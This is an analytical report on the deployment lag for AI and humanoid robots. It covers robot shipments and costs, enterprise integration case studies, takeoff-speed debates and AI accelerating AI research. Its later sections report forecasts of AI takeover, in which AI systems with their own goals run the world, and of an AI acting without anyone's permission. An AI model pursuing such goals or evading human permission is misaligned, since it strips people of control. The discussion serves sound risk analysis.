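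A robot sold to a factory may be used only to collect data. Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Factories installed 603,000 conventional robots that year. Carmakers, among the earliest customers for humanoids, run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of them per company, the secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics told Reuters.

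AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and Unitree shipped more than 7,000, many of them to researchers and teachers. AgiBot has groups of its G2 robots on production lines at the consumer electronics maker Longcheer and the car parts maker Joyson. Galbot announced a successful test at the battery maker CATL. UBTech sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers and expects to ship 5,000 of its industrial Walker S robots this year. In September it opened a factory in Liuzhou that can build more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026).

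Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots passed 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 for the year so far, with most of the growth coming from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). In September, AgiBot delivered its 20,000th robot to a theme park where more than 300 AgiBot machines now work, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026).

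### Agility's accounts

The best financial records come from Agility Robotics, an American company that went public in November. Its humanoid, Digit, carries plastic totes between shelves and conveyors. Agility had $1.8 million of sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Digits have worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, about as many as 32 full-time employees work in a year.

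Agility's humanoid Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024 at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. A person moving one every 20 seconds (an invented pace) would take about 14 working weeks. Agility listed three robots at GXO in October and reports accuracy of about 98% "while on-task". But neither company has said how many robots moved those totes, how fast they worked or how often a person had to step in. GXO is nevertheless extending the arrangement to two more sites in 2027. According to Nexithon Technologies, GXO's chief executive told Forbes that the company hadn't yet earned a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years.

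Agility's planned prices help explain the wait. It expects to charge about $8,500 a month for the next Digit, plus $25,000 for deployment. With the deployment fee spread over five years, that comes to $107,000 a year. A robot that works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, costs about $27 an hour, and one that works a single shift costs about $54. Suppose a warehouse worker costs $30 an hour. The two-shift robot saves a little money if it works as fast as the worker, but at half the speed it costs nearly twice as much as the worker for the same work.

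Large American companies are also putting learned control into robots that look nothing like people. Ambi Robotics trained a parcel-sorting model on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of its robots' work in warehouses, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Ambi Robotics Deploys PRIME-1* (2025). HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Amazon runs a large new model on 500 robots. This is a small trial for Amazon, which says it has deployed a million robots, most of which simply move goods around. Trials can also end abruptly. Amazon announced a multi-armed robot called Blue Jay in October 2025 but was no longer using it four months later, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025).

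### How long would it take to build ten million?

Ten million learned robots would be twice the number of industrial robots in use today. If makers build P robots in the first year and output grows by a factor of q every year, the total after n years is

total = P × (qⁿ − 1) / (q − 1)

Counterpoint expects shipments of just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If annual shipments then double every year, cumulative shipments reach ten million when 2ⁿ − 1 = 200, which takes 7.7 years. If they double every three years, the yearly growth factor q is 1.26 and reaching ten million takes 17 years. The right-hand column starts from 9,000 robots instead, because Counterpoint estimates that 18% of shipments go to factories and warehouses.

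| Growth in annual output | Ten million humanoids | Ten million in factories and warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 210% a year, as Counterpoint expects for 2026 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Doubles every year | 2033 | 2036 |
| Doubles every three years | 2043 | 2050 |
| 9% a year, as for conventional robots since 2015 | 2060 | 2079 |

The growth rate matters far more than the starting point. With yearly doubling, starting with less than a fifth as many robots causes a delay of only three years. Wear matters more when growth is slow. If robots last five years, as Agility assumes, the date when ten million humanoids are in working order hardly changes with yearly doubling, but at 9% growth it moves from 2060 to 2071.

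Forecasters expect humanoid robot shipments to grow by somewhat less than 100% a year. Bank of America's estimates of 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 imply growth of 91% a year. The 2026 estimate already looks too high, since makers would have to ship 52,000 humanoids in the fourth quarter to reach it, more than three times as many as in the third. According to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), SAG expects 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies growth of 70% a year.

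### Parts, power and maintenance

Assembly capacity does not currently limit output. Agility's Oregon factory could build 10,000 robots a year, but it has made only about ten of the new Digits. Parts could limit output if demand rises sharply. A humanoid has 20 or more powered joints, so ten million humanoids would need at least 200 million motors, along with gears and sensors. Many such motors use rare-earth magnets, which come mostly from China, and in 2025 China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets.

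Short battery life is already a problem. Digit runs for two to three hours of heavy use before recharging, according to Sacra. If it charged for an hour after every two and a half hours of work (an invented figure), a warehouse would need seven robots to keep five working, and the two-shift cost would rise from $27 to about $37 an hour. Swappable batteries would solve most of this problem.

Robots also need repairs. At one technician for every 50 robots, ten million robots would need 200,000 technicians, and a small factory with two robots would have to share a technician with its neighbours. Keeping robots apart from people also adds to the cost. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* reports that every Digit robot works in a cage or a separate zone because it can't yet detect people. Agility hopes to change this with the next model.

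### Will this wave be faster than the last?

Production has grown faster than it did for the first industrial robots. Unimation sold its first 200 robots over about nine years, whereas AgiBot went from six prototypes in 2023 to 20,000 deliveries in 2026. Customers can rent robots by the month instead of risking a large sum on one installation. A maker can also use recordings from one customer's robots to improve everyone else's, which was impossible when each robot had its own hand-written program.

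If learning also made it cheap to switch robots between jobs, they could reach the many factories the first wave missed. An executive at Intrinsic, Google's robotics software company, told Manufacturing Dive that 80% of American manufacturing sites have no automation at all. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* projects that an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000 and about $2 an hour to run. At that price, even a robot working at a quarter of human speed would be cheap. But Agility plans to sell its next Digit humanoid for about $200,000, so Roland Berger's projection depends on a price cut of around 90%.

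Sceptics can point out that the orders are much less firm than they sound. GXO may take up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from the American maker Apptronik over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Agility's $300 million of orders come from one customer, a related party, and depend on Agility meeting milestones. Theme parks and laboratories can use tens of thousands of robots that make frequent mistakes, but not millions, so continued growth depends on factories and warehouses, where each failure costs money.

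The sceptics have the better evidence on productive work so far, though a year or two of progress in reliability could change that. The early growth of conventional robots gives a middle estimate. Robots per worker grew by 47% a year in six countries from 1974 to 1985, then slowed. If learned robots in factories and warehouses grew at that rate from 9,000 in 2026, makers would have built ten million by 2042. Agility plans to deploy about 800 of its new Digits in 2027. Whether its customers then order more for the same buildings will be better evidence of the pace than another tripling of shipments to theme parks.

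## Can AI shorten its own deployment lag?

Most of the delays so far come from work that people have to do before a machine is useful, such as programming a robot, connecting an accounting system or rearranging a factory. Unlike electric motors, AI agents might do much of their own installation. If so, the decades that earlier technologies took are a poor guide to how long AI will take.

### The case for a short lag

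The best-known version of this argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, published in June 2024, he predicted that by about 2027 companies would have a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a firm much as a new employee does. Other writers have added a point about competition. Together the premises are:

1. A capable agent uses the same screens, messages and documents as an office worker, so a firm needn't build special connections for it.
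2. Where a firm does need new connections or software, agents can build them.
3. An agent can learn a workplace from its documents, message history and staff, as a new hire does.
4. Firms that adopt slowly will lose customers to faster rivals, including new firms built around AI.

Aschenbrenner accepted that the models of 2024 were hard to put to work. He expected firms to need a lot of tedious effort to fit them into their workflows, and thought the drop-in worker might arrive before they finished. The economic value of AI could then jump. He also expected robotics to take longer, and regulation to slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

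Firms that expect installation to get easier soon may have reason to wait. The hypothetical firm from earlier could save $24,000 a year by spending $60,000 to connect an invoice agent. If better agents will cut that cost to $20,000 within a year, waiting a year loses $24,000 in savings but avoids $40,000 in integration costs. A firm that could save $240,000 a year would lose more by waiting than it would avoid in costs, so it has reason to go ahead at once. Rapid progress can therefore delay adoption temporarily, and low adoption in today's surveys fits Aschenbrenner's argument as well as it fits the opposing one.

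### The case for a long lag

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main opposing case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that most obstacles to using AI lie outside the AI system, so they would remain even if AI keeps improving. Laws change slowly, and organisations change their routines only as fast as people do. Uses that could cause serious harm need evidence from real conditions, which takes time to collect. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so someone has to gather it on site.

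Their evidence on risky uses includes about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. Safety may not be the only reason, because newer methods often make hardly any better predictions. A clearer case is the health-records company Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

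In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between offering a capability and people using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply with GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically. This change to the product overcame people's habits without requiring them to learn anything.

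Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, was surprised that the essay barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues that the sectors least likely to change, such as government, education and other heavily subsidised services, already make up much of the economy, and that their share tends to grow as other work becomes more productive. For example, if half of all working hours go into tasks AI can speed up, and people want the output of both halves in fixed proportions, making the first half ten times as productive would cut the hours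 needed for the same output to 55% of the original. The slow half would take up 91% of those remaining hours. If total hours stayed the same instead, output could rise by only about 80%. Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, though he expects it to spread faster than electricity did.

Cowen also argues that in some kinds of teamwork the weakest member sets the pace, and that this will increasingly be the human. A lawyer who needs two hours to read a contract gains little if the AI drafts it in one minute instead of five. This is a good argument about teams of humans and AIs, but it doesn't apply to work that firms hand over entirely to agents, as Aschenbrenner predicts they will.

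The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), separates a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread new technology through its economy. By the second measure, he found China far from being a scientific superpower. Later that year he told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) that this second capacity can better predict a country's long-term growth. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), his book draws on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. Spreading technology depends partly on a workforce with the skills to install and use it. If AI agents can supply those skills, a country could buy them instead of having to train workers.

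The 69-year gap between two forecasts in a 2023 expert survey reflects the wording of the questions more than a long deployment lag. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only in 2116. That report treats the later date as including economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both dates.

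### Can agents do the integration work?

Agents may not need the graphical interfaces that office workers use. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests agents on 729 tasks in software for IT support, software development and business administration, and argues that a text terminal is enough for this kind of work. The tasks range from looking up a record to completing workflows with several steps.

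Setting up new systems is harder. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 136 tasks, each with 20 to 35 minutes to get an application running with its connections and monitoring. A grader then rebuilt each system from the files the model had submitted. The models solved between 53% and 75% of the tasks. On average, they scored 31 percentage points higher at repairing a broken set-up than at creating a new one. The most common failure was a system that built correctly but didn't start up and stay running.

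On 25 of the tasks, an engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23, while the model alone solved 18. Only one engineer took part, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. But the researchers wrote the applications themselves, so the models did not have to work around ageing systems or ask colleagues for permission. The results support the premise that agents can do much of the technical work, but they do not yet show that a firm could manage without an engineer.

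Records from companies give a better idea of how much time this saves. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations, or moves of software from an old system or format to a new one, carried out by three developers. The model wrote 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as before. If the saving came entirely from the writing, and each change took about the same time to write, writing had taken about two-thirds of the original time (0.50/0.74). A model that wrote every change would then cut the total time by at most two-thirds, unless it also took over the searching and checking.

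That estimate depends on the developers' own judgment, and the programmers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI saved them. Firms may also benefit by taking on work they would otherwise have left undone. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that models made migrations easier to start and finish, but it doesn't compare them with other methods.

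### Stalled projects at Bloomberg

The financial data company Bloomberg used AI on code migrations that had waited for years because they were never urgent. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns, one for C++ projects and one for Python projects. For each project, the system prepared a set of changes and sent it to the team that owned the code. The figures cover changes sent by the end of April 2026.

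| | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of changes | 2,039 | 294 |
| Average agent run | 48 seconds | 7.2 minutes |
| Checks before the owners saw the changes | Built the program and ran its tests | Checked the packaging, but not the application in real use |
| Accepted by 30 June | 34.2% | 10.5% |

At one run per set, a single agent could have produced all 2,333 sets of changes in under three days. The owners had at least two months to respond and accepted 729 sets, which by the company's estimate saved well over a thousand person-days. They made no decision on most of the rest. Corchero and colleagues conclude that producing the changes was the easier part, and that the bottleneck was the effort owners needed to review, test and deploy them.

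Owners probably accepted C++ changes more often because the system had already tested them, but the C++ projects were also more alike, which made it easier to fix an error in all of them at once. Both campaigns were low-priority by design, so their waits were probably longer than an urgent project's would be.

Bloomberg also upgraded its model during the project, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. This let engineers drop some of the code that had compensated for the older model's mistakes, and the precision of their instructions became the main limit on what the model could do. They still didn't let the model verify its own work. A better model could make review less work by writing more thorough tests, but people would still have to decide whether a busy team should deploy a change this month and take responsibility if the application fails.

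### Learning an unfamiliar workplace

Aschenbrenner argued that a model could learn like a new hire, citing among other evidence Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned a rare language from a dictionary and grammar materials in its prompt. Few workplaces have such a complete manual. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists unwritten knowledge of "how we do things here" among the things AI developers can't easily obtain for training.

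At Bloomberg, the source code didn't show which programs people still ran or which versions of other software those programs used. Engineers got this information from production logs and other records, from 12 data sources in all. An agent can therefore learn things that nobody wrote down if a computer recorded them. It can't learn from such records why a manager always gives one customer extra time to pay, but it could ask.

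Someone also has to tell the agent what the firm wants. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $917. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't said how many attempts it took to write. They agreed that the project added to the evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck. For the Python campaign, Bloomberg needed about 4,300 lines of ordinary code and 3,600 lines of prompts and reference material. That much preparatory work is easier to justify for 1,900 projects than for one.

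### Will new firms displace slow ones?

Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) accepts that established organisations adopt AI slowly, but suggests that small newcomers, which have no old routines to change, could overtake them. Surveys of workers might miss this because the newcomers would employ few people. If a firm built around AI has 10 employees and sells as much as its only rival, which has 200, it has half of the market but only about 5% of the workers.

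Some very small firms have grown fast. In July 2025 the Swedish company Lovable, whose software builds apps from written instructions, reported $100 million in annualised revenue with 45 employees, eight months after its launch. But Lovable sells AI tools, and part of its revenue goes to the companies that supply its models. Its success doesn't show that a small AI-based insurer or accounting firm could take customers from a large one.

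Even a large advantage takes time to change an industry. Suppose newcomers have 1% of sales. If their sales double each year relative to those of established firms, they reach half the market in 6.6 years. If their relative sales grow by 50% a year, this takes 11 years, and at 20% a year it takes 25 years. Inefficient firms can also survive for a long time. The economist Chad Syverson found in 2004 that, in a typical American manufacturing industry, plants near the top produced about twice as much from the same inputs as plants near the bottom.

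Competition is weakest in the sectors Cowen worries about. A town can't easily switch to a different planning office, and a new hospital or bank needs a licence however good its software is. Established firms may also buy or copy the newcomers, which would spread AI without displacing the incumbents.

### Safety evidence and the law

A more capable model doesn't shorten the wait for results from real use. The Swedish mammography trial would have needed its two-year follow-up however good the software was. Better AI could help by producing larger improvements, which take fewer patients to detect, or by making simulations more realistic, but regulators would have to accept such evidence.

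*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes three obstacles in law that remain even when AI does good work. Rules against practising law without a licence may stop consumers from using AI directly. In litigation, each side can use cheaper work to create more work for the other, as happened when documents became digital. If filings cost a tenth as much but each side files ten times as many, clients save nothing and judges have ten times as much to read. The third obstacle is the time judges and lawyers need to read and decide.

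More capable AI can affect these obstacles indirectly, because politicians have more reason to change a rule that clearly denies people a good, cheap service. Curl and colleagues discuss reforms including supervised trials of new legal services and wider use of arbitration. Each needs a decision by people who may have reasons to prefer the present system.

### Which obstacles depend on capability?

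As models improve, it becomes more plausible that AI can do integration work and learn how a workplace operates. The case for a long lag therefore depends increasingly on obstacles involving permission, responsibility or waiting for results.

| Obstacle | Does better AI remove it? | What would show this |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting software and moving data | Largely | Agents set up working systems at ordinary firms without an engineer |
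| Reviewing and accepting the work | Partly; people still decide what to deploy and who is responsible | Owners accept most AI changes within days, with no rise in failures |
| Unwritten knowledge | Partly, if records exist or staff explain | An agent needs no custom instructions after a month at a firm |
| Habits and routines | Partly, if suppliers can build the change into a product | Hours of use rise soon after each new release, without retraining |
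| Slow established firms | Only where newcomers can compete | AI-based newcomers gain market share outside the software industry |
| Safety evidence from real use | Little | Regulators approve risky uses mainly on the basis of simulations |
| Licensing and other legal limits | Not directly | Use in licensed professions rises sharply before the rules change |

Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*. Today's agents are far more capable than those of early 2025, but people can still disagree about whether they meet that description. A trial at small firms without engineers would help settle that more than another benchmark would.

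## What does the lag imply for arguments about takeoff speed?

A firm that takes two years to adopt a new AI system delays that system's effect on the economy, but developers can keep improving their systems in the meantime, as long as investors fund the work. Takeoff can therefore be faster when measured by capability than when measured by economic output.

### Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff

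The best-known case for gradual takeoff is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent training AI on human feedback. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world a great deal. Investors have good reason to fund the earlier system. If a company can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on a weaker one that would still transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits.

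Christiano accepted that the AI of the time was slow to deploy, but he thought very powerful AI would be quick to deploy. He therefore expected the deployment time for systems in between to be intermediate.

Paul Christiano proposed a definition that anyone could check afterwards, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with 3 to 4% in recent decades. The research group AI Impacts found that since about 3000 BC, world output had never doubled over any period without first doubling over a period four times as long, though the figures for ancient output are very rough.

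AI output could triple every year and still narrowly pass the test, as a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with a simple case. If AI can do any work that people do, world output is human output plus AI output. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1% to 100% of human output, and the total grew from 1.01 to 2 times human output. That is just short of a doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output over those four years is enough to complete it.

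If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, world output would begin its first one-year doubling (from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output) when AI was producing only 12.5% as much as people. AI would have added only about an eighth to world output in the four years before that, so the test would fail. On this model, slow adoption makes a gradual takeoff more likely because it slows the growth of AI output.

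### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, thinks slow adoption is a reason to expect a sudden takeoff. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argued that regulators and sluggish organisations would keep AI's effect on output small until some AI became powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. Governments already refuse changes that he thinks would greatly increase output, such as open borders and easier housebuilding, so he expected them to forbid AI housebuilders too. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but needed far longer to get permission to sell it. Yudkowsky suggested that a company with an AI capable of ending the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

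He also argued that capability itself could jump. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor releases 0.999 new ones on average, fewer than one neutron in 20,000 is left after 10,000 rounds. At 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of rounds. AI that improves AI might have a similar threshold, so a system just below it could have almost none of the effect of one just above it.

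Christiano answered that some governments would surely let people build factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, even if others refused. He also thought AI would already have doubled the speed of AI research before it could do anything overwhelming. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI in AI research for a long time, and then one day started.

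A long deployment lag supports only Yudkowsky's argument about output. If firms take five years to adopt each new ability, output statistics will look much the same for years whether AI capability is rising steadily or is about to jump. AI has taken over little work so far, which fits his prediction but would also be expected in the early years of a gradual takeoff. Researchers have to look inside AI companies to find out whether capability is about to jump.

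### How the two have changed their minds

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that his test would fail at about 30%. He wrote that he might raise this to 50% if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

AI revenue has also grown much faster than Christiano guessed. In the 2021 exchange, he suggested that income from AI coding tools might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have made it at most $320 million in 2026. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. That growth still took several years of steadily better products.

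He had argued in 2023 that rising revenue was evidence for gradual takeoff. On the gradual view, AI would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. On the sudden view, it would earn less, and he assumed that explosive growth was equally likely to begin during any of the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July 2026, which is four steps along. That rules out two-thirds of the sudden scenarios and so triples the odds of a gradual takeoff.

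Critics replied that believers in sudden takeoff had never made this prediction. Everybody expected AI to earn at least a few billion dollars from jobs such as translation, so early revenue doesn't distinguish the two views. The calculation also leaves out how long revenue takes to grow. Even if revenue tripled every year, it would take more than four years to go from $100 billion to $10 trillion, and AI could become overwhelmingly powerful before then.

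Christiano now thinks this could happen much sooner. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world, and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. In a podcast a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers don't slow down. Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September but was speaking for himself.

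*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his reasons included a new study of AI research at Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He didn't base the forecast on growth in world output. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and soon doubles output within a year, his 2018 test will fail. The test could still pass if people, or the AI itself, took several years to put superintelligence to use.

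Yudkowsky expected AI to go very quickly from the ability of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein, and has since said he was wrong about how long this would take. He still expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods.

### How growth models treat the lag

Tom Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, built one of the most detailed models of takeoff in 2023. It starts from how much computing power developers will use and how much it takes to automate each task. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, he gave these probabilities, on the assumption that human-level AI arrives by 2100:

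| Time from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% | Cognitive tasks in the world economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The first column of probabilities implies a faster takeoff because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive work, it will already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up its own development.

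The table measures what AI can do, but adoption affects which tasks count. Davidson says AI can "readily" do a task if a firm could profitably hand it over after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Suppose the rise from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes three years, but firms need five years to adopt each ability. AI would then be capable of all cognitive work two years before firms had put the first 20% into use. Changing the adoption time shifts the timing of output by several years and the timing of capability by much less, although lower sales could leave developers with less money for computing power.

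GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, calculates how much society would invest in chips, AI training and other capital as AI takes on more tasks. In the basic model, once developers have used enough computing power to automate a task, AI starts doing it with no separate delay for firms to adopt it. The closest thing to an adoption parameter is the adjustment cost, an extra cost of expanding investment quickly. Raising it spreads the construction of data centres and chip factories over more years. This delays capability as well as output, because developers need the data centres to train better models.

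Other economists, including Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, have studied economies in which the slowest tasks limit output. The simplest version takes Cowen's example of two halves of the economy and lets the share vary. If people want all goods in fixed proportions and total working hours stay the same, output relative to today is

output = 1 / (b/a + 1 − b)

Here b, the adoption parameter, is the share of today's working hours spent on tasks that AI has sped up, and a is how many times faster those tasks have become.

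| | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| AI used for half of all work | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| AI used for 90% of all work | 5.3 | 9.9 |

In one model of automation, making AI a hundred times better raises output by only 10% if people use it for half of all work. Using the original AI for 90% of work instead nearly triples output. However capable AI becomes, output in this model can't double until people use AI for at least half of all work. For output to double in four years, people would have to put AI into most of the world's offices, farms and building sites within a few years.

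The assumption of fixed proportions is too strict, since people buy more of whatever gets cheaper, and AI could also create products that nobody sells today. But the model explains how output can grow slowly while AI gets much better, and it gives no reason to think that the AI will be weak.

### The overhang

Some writers call the gap between the best AI and the AI in ordinary use an overhang. If capability doubles every D months and the lag is L months, the frontier is ahead of deployed systems by a factor of

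2^(L/D)

With a two-year lag and a doubling every six months, the factor is 2^(24/6), or 16. At the most recently reported pace for METR's time horizons, a doubling every 3.6 months, the factor is about 100.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months (2019–2025 average) | Every 6 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 years | 11 | 16 | 100 |
| 5 years | 380 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

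The gap calculated from actual records is smaller than the one in the right-hand column because progress was slower until recently. The best horizon rose from about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026. If a bank had approved o3 at its release and never replaced it, the best horizon would by then be about 22 times that of the bank's model. The formula with 3.6-month doublings gives a ratio of 39.

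The bottom row mainly shows what happens when one extends an exponential trend too far. Even a one-year forecast is difficult. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A few weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative.

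A factor of 100 means that AI can complete tasks 100 times as long, with a 50% success rate, when software can check the answer. It doesn't mean that the AI is 100 times as useful or that upgrading would multiply a firm's output by 100. A company whose tasks all take ten minutes might gain almost nothing. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal figures suggests that the gap may also be growing more slowly on ordinary work.

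The factor also does not mean that firms are using two-year-old models. An office that buys AI over the internet may get the newest model on the day it comes out and still use it only for drafting emails. When such a firm lets AI do more, it could gain several years of progress at once. If many firms in an industry were waiting for the same legal change, output could rise abruptly even though the technology had improved smoothly.

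### AI developers as their own customers

Internal deployment, an AI developer's use of its own models in its own work, avoids most of the usual delays. The developer needs no outside customer, and much of the work happens on computers it already controls. Staff can use a model months before its release, and they can easily check much of its work with software tests and training results. If AI speeds up the developer's research, it helps to build the next model while most other firms are still deciding how to use the current one.

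AI already writes most of the code at some AI developers. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that AI wrote 70 to 90% of the company's code. People still chose many of the experiments and judged the results, so this figure doesn't measure AI's share of the research. Later that year, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

The best evidence on the pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

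Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement, a combined score on many benchmarks, had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

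Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

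Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it.

Christiano also used a doubling as his milestone in 2021, saying that once AI had made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the series would end within a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). Cotra reaches a similar date by extrapolating from METR's report, and calls the extrapolation naive. But Christiano's milestone was for the whole field, where METR estimates a speedup of 1.4 times,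 and he offered the six and three months only as an illustration.

### Could computing power hold research back?

AI researchers need to run experiments, and AI that writes code faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Suppose people spend six days of a typical ten-day project thinking and programming, and four waiting for results. If AI cuts the six days to one, the project takes five days and research goes twice as fast. Even if AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take four days, so research can't go more than 2.5 times as fast. A company in this position would see its research speed double shortly before the speed-up reached its limit.

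It could avoid this limit by using AI to design smaller experiments, make the software run faster, or predict which experiments will fail. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR also found no strong diminishing returns.

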